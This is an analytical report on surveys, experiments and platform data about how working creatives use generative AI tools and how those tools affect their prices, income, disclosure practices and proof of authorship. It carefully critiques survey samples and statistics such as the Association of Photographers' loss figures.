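# What surveys and field studies show about how working creatives use generative tools

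## Creative work, generative tools and the questions the studies ask

Generative tools are programs that produce text, images or code from a written request, called a prompt. Some stand alone, like ChatGPT, and others are built into existing products, such as Photoshop or a code editor. Illustrators, designers, photographers, writers, translators and programmers have worked alongside them since 2022. Researchers have studied how this has affected the work and the people who make a living from it, using questionnaires, experiments, records from freelance marketplaces and art sites, and government employment statistics. Their results often seem contradictory, largely because the studies asked different questions about different groups of people.

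### Who counts, and how they earn

In this report, a working creative is anyone who earns income from illustration, design, photography, writing, translation or programming, whether employed or freelance. Programming is included because British official statistics include it and because researchers have run their best experiments with programmers. The UK's culture department, DCMS, classes an industry as creative according to the share of its jobs that are in creative occupations. Creative PEC's *National Statistics on the Creative Industries* gives the usual threshold as 30% and lists IT, software and computer services among the nine subsectors that qualify. Applying a finding about code to pictures or prose needs a separate argument each time, partly because these groups earn their money so differently.

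Most programmers draw a salary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, counts about 1.7 million software developer jobs in 2025, with a median wage of $135,980, and the careers site MyFuture puts the self-employed share at 3%. The careers guide Vault, in *Employment Prospects*, puts the share at about 18% for graphic designers. Among craft and fine artists, who include illustrators, 58% work for themselves, according to the Bureau's *Craft and Fine Artists*. These shares come from different sources and are not strictly comparable, but differences in measurement are unlikely to explain a gap between 3% and 58%.

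The simplest of the several ways freelancers earn is a commission, a fee for a piece of work made to order. Often, though, the client buys a licence, meaning permission to use the picture for a stated purpose, place and period. Brighton Illustrators Group's *Derek Brazell's Advice on Fees*, an undated write-up of a talk, lists some typical amounts: £230 to £250 for up to a quarter page in a medium-circulation magazine, £800 to £1,000 for the cover of an adult novel, and £6,500 to £7,000 for a year of UK advertising for a large snack company. These amounts may be old, but they illustrate how the fee depends much more on the use of the picture than on the hours spent drawing it. Illustrators of children's picture books mostly get an advance and then a royalty, a payment that depends on sales, though *How Publishers Pay Illustrators*, a page by the agency MAA Illustrations, adds that publishers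 sometimes offer a flat fee when a book needs very little artwork. A client may also want to own the work outright, and CUNY's *Thinking about Artist Contracts* advises illustrators to settle that before signing.

Who benefits when a job takes less time depends on how the worker is paid. A salaried programmer who finishes in half the time earns the same that month, and the employer gains the spare hours. An illustrator on a fixed licence fee keeps all the time she saves, at least until rivals with the same tool start to undercut her. Royalties depend on how well the book sells, regardless of how long the work took.

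The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the wage survey behind the American figures does not collect the pay of self-employed workers. The published median of $55,290 for craft and fine artists therefore leaves out more than half of the people in the occupation.

### Which tools, and when

The image generators DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public within a few months of each other in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. Programmers got a generative tool slightly earlier with GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type. It began as a preview in 2021 and went on sale in June 2022. In 2023 Adobe built image generation into Photoshop, so designers could come across a generative tool in software they already used.

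By 2025 programmers also had agents, systems that take a goal and work through the steps themselves, editing files, running tests and fixing what fails. Agents have since spread beyond code. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes current systems that use browsers and software tools to carry out multi-step work under human direction.

The date of a study matters because its results apply to the tools available at the time. The experiments also cover a narrow range of work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research on employment, reports that over 70% of the experimental studies set simple, well-defined tasks and that most used GPT-based models.

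### Speed, demand and income

Researchers sometimes confuse three questions, and people reporting on their work do so more often: whether a tool makes a person faster or improves the work, whether it leads clients and employers to want more or less of that person's work, and how it affects the person's income.

Economists distinguish two effects a tool can have on demand for human work. Substitution means the tool does work a client or employer would otherwise have paid a person for. Complementarity means the tool raises the value of a person's work, or the demand for it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues illustrate the difference with self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilot, which makes pilots more valuable. The same image generator can have both effects. A café owner who generates her own menu drawings has stopped paying an illustrator. But an art director who can now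 mock up ten ideas in a morning may persuade a client to pay for a bigger campaign that employs one.

Some authors use "substitute" and "complement" differently. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) calls the tool a substitute when a writer lets it produce the text directly, and a complement when the writer uses it for brainstorming or advice. These definitions describe how a person works, not whether they lose work. A copywriter may keep all her clients while letting the tool write every first draft, or lose them without ever using it.

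Demand alone does not determine pay either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that a tool can raise wages if it takes over the less expert parts of a job, because the expert parts remain, but can lower wages, even as employment rises, if it gives the expert skill to many more people. The same review reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and falls of 20–50% in demand for skills such as writing and translation on online labour markets. Both findings can be true, because the trials measured how people performed tasks and the marketplace studies measured how much of that work clients bought.

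AI exposure, which readers often mistake for a measure of demand, is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that current models could do or speed up. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues use, a task scores 1 if a general-purpose system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, one half if that would need extra software or an ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then weight each score by the share of working time the task takes up and add the results. The value of one half is a convention, and they found that their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the standard 2023 benchmark depending on the value chosen.

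This calculation does not measure job losses, although some analysts use exposure scores to predict them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that its own scores do not forecast employment or wages. Most of the sources it combined also leave out image and video generation, so the scores are a weak guide to illustration in particular.

### An illustrator's month

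Working faster may not raise a creative's income, as an invented example shows. An illustrator sells 10 commissions a month at £300 each. Each takes her 10 hours, so she earns £3,000 for 100 hours, or £30 an hour. A generative tool then cuts the time per picture to 6 hours. Her competitors use the same tool, and competition lowers the price by the same 40%, to £180, so she still earns £30 an hour.

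Her earnings now depend on how many more pictures clients order at the lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in orders when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity stays constant throughout the fall, the new number of orders is 10 × 0.6^(−elasticity), because the new price is 0.6 times the old one. An elasticity of 0.5 gives about 12.9 orders, and an elasticity of 1.5 gives about 21.5.

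| Case | Price | Orders | Hours | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | £300 | 10 | 100 | £3,000 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | £180 | 12.9 | 77 | £2,320 |
| Elasticity 1.5 | £180 | 21.5 | 129 | £3,870 |
| Elasticity 0.5, clients generate 30% themselves | £180 | 9.0 | 54 | £1,630 |
| Elasticity 1.5, clients generate 30% themselves | £180 | 15.1 | 90 | £2,710 |

The tool speeds her up by the same amount in every row after the first, but her income falls by nearly a quarter in one case and rises by more than a quarter in another. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, where the extra orders just make up for the lower price.

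Even in the good case, she earns £30 an hour, as before, because the price and the hours per picture fell by the same proportion. The extra £870 is pay for 29 more hours of work. If she can work only 100 hours a month, she completes between 16 and 17 pictures and earns £3,000 again. Her clients get the whole gain in efficiency. If the price had stayed at £300, she would have earned her £3,000 in 60 hours, at £50 an hour.

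The last two rows add clients who skip the illustrator and generate the picture themselves. If they do this for 30% of the orders that the lower price would have brought in, her income falls even at an elasticity of 1.5. At that elasticity, losing only about 23% of the orders cancels the gain. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), cheaper work expands demand for an occupation when buyers respond strongly to price and technology cannot easily replace the worker. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily technology can replace the worker. The paper's example of a middling value, 1, is an AI-written newsletter that still needs a person to check the facts and edit it.

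The example assumes that every rival has the tool, that competition passes the entire saving on to clients, that the pictures are as good as before, that the tool is free, and that the illustrator keeps her share of the market without spending more time looking for clients. Real markets will violate these assumptions. Both elasticities are made up, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

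It also leaves out income from other sources. In the theoretical model of *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), creators lose sales to AI but still end up better off because they receive a share of the revenue from AI-generated content in return for the work used to train the AI. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a loosely similar result from a survey of the UK's Association of Photographers. Members who responded reported a 10% rise in income over the year, although 58% of them had lost work to generative AI. The reason for the rise can't be determined from these figures.

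### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

That survey also has a common weakness, which is that only about 600 of an estimated 3,000 members answered. If none of the 2,400 who didn't answer had lost work, the true share would be about 12%, and if all of them had, it would be about 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range cannot be narrowed from the answers alone. This kind of error is called selection bias, and it arises when the people who answer a survey, adopt a tool or stay in a job differ from those who do not.

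Comparisons between users and non-users can also be misleading because the two groups may differ in other ways. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* reports that frequent users of AI had both higher job satisfaction and more burnout. That link became much weaker once the analysis accounted for stable differences between individuals, which suggests that it partly reflected who the heavy users were and what jobs they held.

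A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning people or tasks to the tool at random, so that the two groups differ, on average, only in whether they have the tool. It is the best method for studying speed and quality, but it can mislead about income. If half of a small group of illustrators are given the tool, they will finish sooner and, at unchanged prices, earn more per hour. The price in the example fell because everybody had the tool, and a small trial cannot reproduce that.

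When researchers can't randomly assign a tool, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose that illustrators on a marketplace averaged 20 jobs a month before an image generator came out and 15 a year later, a drop of 5. Over the same year, event photographers on the marketplace, whose clients need someone there in person, went from 20 to 18, a drop of 2. The method attributes 2 of the 5 jobs the illustrators lost to causes that affected both groups, such as a weak economy, and the other 3 to the generator.

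This estimate assumes that, without the generator, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If illustrators had already been losing 3 more jobs a year than photographers before 2022, the generator may have had no effect. If each photographer also lost one job because of the generator, the true loss for illustrators is 4 and the method understates it. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, make a broadly similar comparison between illustrators on the art-sharing site Pixiv whose favourite subjects, such as Pokémon, attracted many AI-generated pictures and those whose subjects attracted fewer.

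Surveys can show what creatives do with the tools and how they believe their work has changed, including commissions they think they lost, but only for the people who reply. Randomised trials can show whether the version of a tool being tested makes the participants faster or better at the tasks they are given. Platform records can show what clients bought and what creators posted before and after a tool came out, but not the work that moved off the platform. National statistics can show whether jobs and wages changed across whole occupations, if the samples are large enough. British samples may be too small. In August 2025, the statistics regulator suspended the accreditation of the employment series in DCMS's *Economic Estimates* (2025) at the department's own request, because small samples had made the figures too volatile.

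## How creatives use the tools, refuse them or are told to use them

Surveys published in 2026 put the share of creatives who use generative tools at work anywhere from 15% to 87%. University researchers got the lowest figure and a company that sells AI tools got the highest, but an online design magazine got 86%, so the results seem to depend more on who answered the surveys than on who paid for them.

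### Finding the respondents

For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), Jiang, Taylor and Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work, and 88% never used image generators. The survey also found that 99% disliked the technology, and 92% disliked it strongly.

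Anyone who had earned income from visual art could take part, so the sample includes tattoo artists and videographers as well as illustrators. Three quarters made their living mainly from art. The researchers recruited 35 people through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. They recruited the other 343 online, through a form that contacts of the first author, a professional illustrator, shared on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. The online applicants had to send evidence such as a portfolio before they received the survey. Nobody was paid to take part.

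The portfolio check kept out impostors, but it didn't affect who wanted to reply. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a survey presented as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong, negative views. Sharing the link among friends probably added to this, because friends tend to agree. Even so, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites the figures as showing that 85% of artists refuse the technology completely. The question covered only their work, and some of them may well use a chatbot at home.

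The high figure comes from Envato, a Shutterstock company that sells creative assets and AI tools. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026), an article marked as sponsored, reports that 87% of the 1,033 creatives Envato surveyed in 103 countries and territories used AI at work at least occasionally, and 58% used it every day. Shutterstock's president, Hichame Assi, told May that the company began the surveys after seeing creatives in its own community use AI in client jobs. If Envato recruited its respondents from that community, they already bought digital material to save time, and some of them probably bought AI tools from Envato.

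Daily AI use in Envato's surveys rose from 49% to 58% in a year, while the share actively avoiding AI rose from 3% to 8%. Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art* puts the first sample at over 1,700, so the second was much smaller. If the mix of countries or trades also differed, that could explain part of either change.

Adobe, which also sells generative tools, found less daily use than Envato did. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) covers nearly 2,000 people in the US, the UK and Japan. Among the US professionals, 41% of graphic designers and 34% of illustrators and artists used AI daily. Adobe ended the questionnaire for anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, which raises the figures, though probably not by much. If it excluded 10 of every 100 people, a 40% rate among the rest would be 36% of everyone. People who refuse the tools are usually familiar with them,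 so the screening would have kept most of them in.

How a survey defines a creative has a larger effect. Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) describes its survey as covering 1,433 working creatives, but 827 of them are "creators", a group that Adobe defines to include hobbyists. The survey did hide Adobe's name from respondents, which removes one reason to give flattering answers. An even broader definition, based on how often people publish digital content, gives higher numbers. In a release for India about a Harris Poll survey that used this definition and covered over 16,000 creators in eight countries, Adobe (2026) reports that 96% use AI tools on mobile devices.

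The magazine Creative Boom surveyed 882 creative professionals for *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), with the UK and US most heavily represented. Although 86% used AI tools in their work, only 10% thought AI's overall effect on the industry was positive, while 58% called it mixed and 28% negative. Creative Boom's explanation is that people adopt the tools because they feel they have to. That is plausible, but someone can also like a tool and dislike what it does to an industry.

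Most of the gap between the surveys must come from which illustrators each one reached. "AI tools" can include a chatbot that tidies a designer's invoices, but that explains little of the gap, because Jiang and colleagues counted text tools as well and still found that only 15% used anything. The mix of professions doesn't explain it either, since a third of Adobe's American illustrators used AI daily. Neither 15% nor 87% is a usable estimate for working creatives in general. Jiang and colleagues do show that about 320 artists, most of them living mainly from art, were working without generative tools three years after the image generators came out.

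### Ideas, finishing and administration

Comparisons within one survey are safer because the answers come from the same sample. Adobe's survey of nearly 2,000 people asked about six tasks, and each percentage below is a share of the people who do that task.

| Task | Needs a great deal of creativity | Very enjoyable | Use AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching references and styles | 30% | 42% | 86% |
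| Brainstorming | 56% | 54% | 83% |
| Preparing final work (sizes, formats) | 31% | 36% | 74% |
| Revising after feedback | 24% | 27% | 67% |
| Organising files | 18% | 23% | 65% |
| Reviewing with collaborators or clients | 27% | 41% | 56% |

In this table, creatives use AI most for research and brainstorming, and brainstorming is the task they most often call creative and enjoyable. Organising files, which they enjoy least, ranks second from bottom for AI use. This does not match the common hope that the tools will take the chores and leave people the interesting work.

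Creatives can use AI to brainstorm without taking ideas from it. One creative director told Adobe that their team thinks up ideas for a client before giving the brief to an AI. If the AI produces any of the same ideas, the team starts again.

The hope that generative AI will take over chores is better supported for finishing work. Among US photo professionals, 58% made substantial use of it to remove distracting backgrounds and 45% to retouch colour and tone, but only 8% to set up cameras and lights.

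Small changes in a question can change these numbers a lot. Adobe's two June reports give 56% and 24% for the use of AI in reviews with collaborators. The 24% covers only US professionals, which may explain part of the difference. Adobe also let people answer that AI helped with some aspects of a task or with a substantial amount of it, and the two reports may have used different cutoffs.

Artists who avoid image generators sometimes use text tools for tasks other than making art. Respondents to the survey by Jiang and colleagues mentioned finding marketing keywords for Amazon and transcribing meetings. Others had tried image tools early on and stopped, because the results were unusable or because they learned that developers had trained the models on artists' work without permission. Refusing takes effort now that ordinary software includes the tools. One graphic designer had stopped updating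 Photoshop and kept having to switch off new features.

### Clients, employers and peers

Superiors and clients often influence whether artists use generative AI. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether they encouraged or discouraged it, the answers split roughly into thirds between encouragement, discouragement and neither. Some respondents chose "neither" because their clients disagreed with one another. One illustrator said publishers firmly enforced a ban while advertisers were less strict.

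The artists who were discouraged from using AI were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients. The clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation, and some of these artists had picked clients who felt that way. Restrictions can also apply to only one stage of the work. An art director told Adobe that her team could use AI for storyboards and mock-ups but could not put AI-generated people in a finished advertisement.

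Clients on general freelance platforms are much keener on AI use. Hwang, Wong and colleagues surveyed 145 of them for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) and found that 81% encouraged it in some form, including 39% who wanted freelancers to use it as much as possible. Only 14% discouraged it entirely. These clients buy many kinds of work, from spreadsheets to research, so their views are weak evidence of what people who commission book covers want.

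Pressure to use the tools came mostly from employers. Among the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, those whose superiors encouraged AI tended to have formal jobs, and the usual argument was efficiency. One respondent's former boss told staff that anyone who wanted a future at the company had to embrace AI, although every department trying it had reported that it did some things much worse. Some employers also require AI skills when hiring. In Adobe's count of US job advertisements for creative professionals in April 2026, mid-sized and large companies explicitly required these skills in 18% of their advertisements, and very small businesses in 8%. Adobe also reports that the overall share rose from 10% to 15% in six months, but this is less certain because it changed its source of advertisements between the two counts.

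Peers mostly discourage using the tools. A scientific illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors would blacklist anyone caught with AI art, and many conventions ban it from the area where artists sell their work. One illustrator's warning can't show how often blacklisting happens, but believing it is enough to make someone avoid the tools or hide that they use them.

Generative tools can shorten deadlines even for artists who refuse to use them. Of the artists surveyed, 33% said that expected turnaround times had become shorter, and 65% had seen no change. Only 15% used the tools, so at least 18% must have faced shorter deadlines without using them, if roughly the same people answered both questions. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), 94% of professionals said AI helped them produce work more quickly. Clients who get quick work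 from one supplier may come to expect it from all of them.

### What clients are told

More than half of the AI users in Envato's survey had used AI on key client work without telling the client. Since 87% of respondents were users, that is at least 44% of everyone who answered. Some clients may not have minded, so the figure doesn't show how many users broke a promise.

Hwang and colleagues studied why freelancers don't tell clients they use AI. They interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed 100 more, working in many fields, and about 79% used AI. The most common practice was to disclose it only if the client asked. Many took silence or a tight deadline as permission. One said that a client who wanted 500 spreadsheet tasks done by the following Wednesday had clearly approved using AI. Nearly two thirds also believed that clients could spot AI most of the time from the work alone. Clients were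 much less sure, rating their own ability at 3.1 on a five-point scale. A freelancer may therefore assume the client knows about the AI use when the client does not.

Written rules were of limited help because clients and freelancers read them differently. When a client allowed AI only for "minor" tasks, both agreed that proofreading was minor. But all the clients classed generating ideas as major, while many freelancers thought early brainstorming was minor. This disagreement matters in illustration and design, where brainstorming is among the most common uses of AI.

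Hwang and colleagues also found that freelancers disclosed AI use more readily under policies that encouraged AI, while clients demanded disclosure more often under policies that discouraged or banned it.

Queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) described undisclosed AI images as deceiving the audience and wanted them labelled. Most of these artists earned nothing from their art, so they had no clients to lose by disclosing AI use.

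### Faster work and lower prices

Only one in four respondents to Envato's survey reported any financial benefit from AI. D&AD, the British design and advertising body, offers one explanation. It reports that 70% of agencies had not changed what they charge even though AI had made the work faster, and concludes that the gain has gone to clients (D&AD, 2026). That follows if an agency bills by the hour, but an agency that charges a fixed price per project keeps the saving, as does an illustrator on a fixed fee. According to May (2026), in *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, the report draws on 197 in-depth conversations in 30 countries and an analysis of more than 10,000 award entries. Shutterstock Studios sponsored it. Conversations with creative leaders, some of them lecturers, can't show precisely what share of agencies kept their prices the same, but they are a reasonable way to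 learn how agencies think about price.

Freelancers at the cheap end of the market describe falling prices. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. He recruited them through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, and 25 were students. Of the 30, 21 used generative AI and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Thirteen were in both groups. In design and media, 10 of the 11 used it, compared with 15% in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Five of nine developers used it, as did six of nine freelancers in marketing and writing.

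Thirteen of the 30 both used the tools and saw them replace work, close to the 11 or so expected by chance if these were unrelated. Eleven of the sixteen reconciled the two by saying that the work at risk belonged to others, whether beginners, people doing basic tasks or people in another sector. A web developer thought that graphic design and writing had suffered badly while web work was still in demand.

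Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts the tools to stay ahead of those whom AI will replace, but competitors and clients have the same tools, and the price falls for everyone. The same thing happened to the illustrator mentioned earlier, whose fee dropped from £300 to £180. One interviewee said that his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charged one to three. He blamed underbidding by inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and design platforms such as Canva.

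Prices can also fall without anyone using the tool, because clients can use the threat of AI to bargain, even if they couldn't do the job with it. Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, told Hasan that clients offered her less, saying they could do the job with AI too.

Only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan coded the interviews with a language model's help and no second human coder. He presents the bind as a proposition to test. The interviews make it believable, but confirming it would require records of the prices clients paid.

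Clients who generate a first version themselves may still hire someone to fix it. In *From Producing to Validating*, a position paper drawing on an interview study that was still under way, Rajpal (2026) argues that this is becoming a large part of freelance work. The freelancers interviewed said that clients now use AI for routine jobs, notice the telltale signs in the result, and pay someone less to correct it than they once paid for original work. Rajpal compares this with translation, where agencies pay translators a discounted rate to repair a machine's draft. Repairing a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch, so the translator may do harder work for less money.

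Two of Hasan's interviewees described similar jobs. One said that clients often built 60 to 70% of a piece of software with AI, got stuck, and then needed a fairly senior developer, which undercuts Rajpal's claim that the market treats correction as work almost anyone can do. This may not apply to illustration, because a client can publish a mediocre picture as it is but has to find someone competent to finish a program that doesn't run. For prose, the need for a skilled person probably depends on whether errors have consequences, as they do in a contract and usually don't in a product description.

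### Skill and enjoyment

Rajpal expects correction work to reduce skill as well as pay. A freelance writer who spends her days correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing, and she has no employer to train her. D&AD has a similar worry about agencies, where AI now does the repetitive jobs that juniors used to learn from. Both arguments are sensible, but neither is based on measurements of how anyone's ability changed.

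Some young creatives seem to share the concern. In Adobe's survey, 39% of US creative professionals aged 18 to 24 were excited about AI, compared with 54% of those aged 25 to 34. One young person who resisted AI enjoyed learning through mistakes and said that AI often skipped that process. Another preferred to make their own fixes to find out what they could improve. Daily use was also lower among people with one or two years' experience, at 18%, than among those with six to nine years, at 47%.

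These results seem to clash with another Adobe study, in which 77% of Americans training to enter creative work called generative AI very or extremely important to their future careers. But 93% of them were switching from other fields such as engineering and accounting, and over half had no formal creative education. They may value the tools because they can't yet do the work without them.

Creatives' enjoyment depends partly on whether the result feels like their own. A graphic designer told Adobe that the posters she made with AI looked good but left her feeling that she had "cheated kinda". A creative director had started drawing more again because of AI.

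Questions about originality often get strong answers, partly because of how researchers ask them. According to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*, DIGIT Lab, a University of Exeter research centre, found that 81% of UK designers agreed that AI-generated work "often feels homogenised" and is less likely to connect with audiences, against 63% of writers and journalists and 78% across all the professions. The question combines two claims and its wording is leading. The gap between designers and writers is more informative than either percentage, since everyone presumably got the same wording.

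### Proving who made a picture

Artists who never use generative tools can still have to prove it. Several respondents to the survey by Jiang and colleagues worried about false accusations, and one now records the making of most pieces as evidence. People often can't tell by looking whether an image is AI-generated. In one online experiment with 12,500 participants, people distinguished real images from AI-generated ones only about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

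*But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 interviews to describe a test that artists and customers in a Chinese community for anime-style commissions invented to settle disputes over whether an artist used AI. Members expect artists to oppose AI publicly, and customers pay partly for the time and care of drawing by hand. Someone who suspects an artist can challenge her to an "AI duidu", a livestreamed drawing bet. The two sides agree on terms and often deposit money with an intermediary, sometimes two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a new picture live to the accuser's specification. Community members vote on whether she made the disputed picture without AI, and the intermediary pays the winner.

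The test measures whether the artist can draw, which is only indirect evidence of whether she used AI to make the disputed picture. A skilled artist could have generated the picture and still draw well on camera, and an honest one could freeze in front of a hostile audience. Community members also disagreed about whether tracing, pose references and automated brushes counted as using AI.

Apart from a couple still in progress, every contest that the interviewees described ended with the accuser winning or the two sides calling it off. The accusations may have been mostly right, or the vote may favour accusers. Shen and colleagues can't tell which, since only three of the 17 interviewees had been accused and most were accusers or intermediaries. One of the three, an 18-year-old whose contest never took place, later reported cyberbullying to the police.

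## Surveys of lost commissions and lower income

Hasan's evidence of falling prices came from three freelancers. Trade associations and unions have asked thousands of creatives whether they have lost work or income to AI. The share reporting losses ranges from 12% in a Japanese survey to 58% among British photographers.

### British illustrators

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46% of the 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past 12 months, and 22% of those said it had fallen by more than half. Clients had pressed 31% of respondents to accept lower fees. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported the results in detail in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), drawing on the British trade magazine The Bookseller.

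Clients had also sent AI-generated pictures to 62% of the illustrators as part of a brief, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw such pictures. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, on a Brazilian comics site, that comics artists have lost work to AI and also been hired to redraw its output. So the same client can use AI instead of an illustrator for one commission and hire her to redraw AI output for another, though the second job pays less if Rajpal is right about correction work.

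The association warned against blaming AI for all of this, citing a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets. The warning is more credible because the association campaigns on AI and had a reason to leave it out.

Its estimates of money lost cover only the respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could put a figure on it. More than half of them had lost at least £2,500 in 12 months, four in ten at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter £10,000 or more, so the median loss was between £2,500 and £5,000. The 2025 survey found an average loss of £9,262 among those affected. A blog post, SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026), reports this as a third of illustrators each bearing "five-figure losses", but the average is below £10,000, and a few very large losses can pull an average far above what most people lost. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University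 of Glasgow, surveyed 1,451 visual artists and found a median self-employed income of £12,500 among those whose main occupation was art, so a loss of £2,500 would be a fifth of that group's median.

The rise from 32% to 46% is hard to interpret because the Association of Illustrators changed how it recruited respondents. In 2025 it surveyed its own members for a government consultation on copyright and AI. In 2026 it published an open form and asked people to share it with illustrators, agents, educators and graduates across the UK. According to the invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the answers will support campaigning and direct conversations with government. The invitation also lists effects that some illustrators are already seeing, including reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI-generated images in the commissioning process, all of which appear in the results. The association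 did invite people whom AI had not affected, but an illustrator who has lost a job has more reason to spend ten minutes on the form than one who has nothing to report.

The mix of respondents could have affected the overall figure. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of everyone else. For the two rates to average 46%, about 42% of respondents must have placed themselves in a marginalised group. If only 20% had, the same rates would have given 41% overall. With none, the figure would have been 36%, still above the 32% of 2025. This difference alone therefore can't explain the whole rise, though other differences between the two samples might.

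The earliest British figures date from January 2024, when the Society of Authors, a union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received 787 responses. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators had already lost work due to generative AI, while 37% of illustrators and 43% of translators said it had reduced the value of their income. In both professions, more people reported reduced income than lost work. AI may have pushed down prices for people who kept their clients, or people may find it easier to blame AI for a general decline than for a particular loss.

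The 787 respondents also included novelists, poets and journalists, so the 26% figure for illustrators comes from a much smaller group. If 100 illustrators answered, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 17% and 35%, even with a random sample. That range includes the 32% reported a year later.

### British photographers

In the Association of Photographers' survey of January 2026, 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. The response rate was 20%, so the share of all members who had lost such work could be anywhere from 11.6% to 91.6%, depending on how many of the members who didn't respond had also lost work.

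The share of all members who lost work is 11.6% plus 0.8 times the rate among those who didn't answer. If a fifth of nonrespondents lost work, the overall share would be about 28%. For it to be a majority, the rate among nonrespondents would have to be above 48%. It may well be that high, but the survey can't show whether it is. The range of possible shares is 80 points wide because 80% of members didn't answer. By comparison, the sampling error for 600 people chosen at random would be about 4 points either way.

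The same calculation would give a worse result for the Society of Authors, since at most 6% of its members answered. The calculation is impossible for the Association of Illustrators' open form, because nobody knows how many illustrators saw the link.

The figure of 3,000 is also too large for calculating these bounds. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release for a joint campaign, lists students, agents and affiliated businesses among the members. If 2,000 of the members were working photographers and all the respondents came from that group, the bounds would be about 17% and 87%.

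The money figures have more serious problems. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* puts the average reported loss at £34,900, up 142% from £14,400 a year earlier. The press release misreported this as income being "down by 142%", but a photographer's takings cannot fall by more than 100%. PetaPixel reported that the respondents' income had actually risen by 10% over the year.

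A photographer can report a large loss to AI and still earn more than the year before, if she measures the loss against what she would have earned without AI. Suppose she earned £60,000 one year and £66,000 the next, and believes she would have earned £100,900 had clients not turned to image generators. She would put her loss at £34,900, even though her income rose 10%. The £100,900 depends on her guess about jobs that nobody offered her, whereas the £66,000 comes from her invoices. If the 10% compares two different sets of respondents, part of the rise may also be due to better-paid people answering the second time.

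The association then scaled the losses up. *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, by its chief executive, Isabelle Doran, gives a total of £43.2 million for the earlier survey, which is £14,400 times 3,000. *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*, on the commercial photography blog PhotoWorkout, gives £104.7 million for 2026, which is £34,900 times 3,000. Both totals assume that members who didn't answer lost as much as those who did, and that students and agencies lost photographic commissions at the same rate. The losses of the 2026 respondents alone add up to about £21 million if the average covers all 600 of them, or about £12 million if it covers only the 58% who lost work.

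The quoted 65% fall in licensed pictures seems to contain a similar mistake. It matches the fall in the totals that PhotoWorkout reports, from 1.8 million to 628,000, but the average number of commissioned images licensed per person fell by 54%, from 10,500 to 4,800. Dividing each total by its average gives about 171 people in 2025 and 131 in 2026, so part of the 65% fall is probably a drop in the number of people who answered the question. A fall of 54% per person would still be large, but an average over 131 people can change a great deal if one or two with enormous archives drop out.

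### Novelists, comics artists and Swedish illustrators

Between February and May 2025, university researcher Clementine Collett anonymously surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 agents and publishing staff. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% of the novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to do so in future. As in other surveys, the people who chose to reply may not be representative.

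Much of the lost income seems to come from work outside fiction. Collett says that most authors can't live on their novels and depend on freelance copywriting or translation, and that this work is drying up. Some novelists also blamed competition from AI-generated books, and others had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. The 39% is therefore better evidence about the market for commercial prose than about whether readers are choosing machine-written novels.

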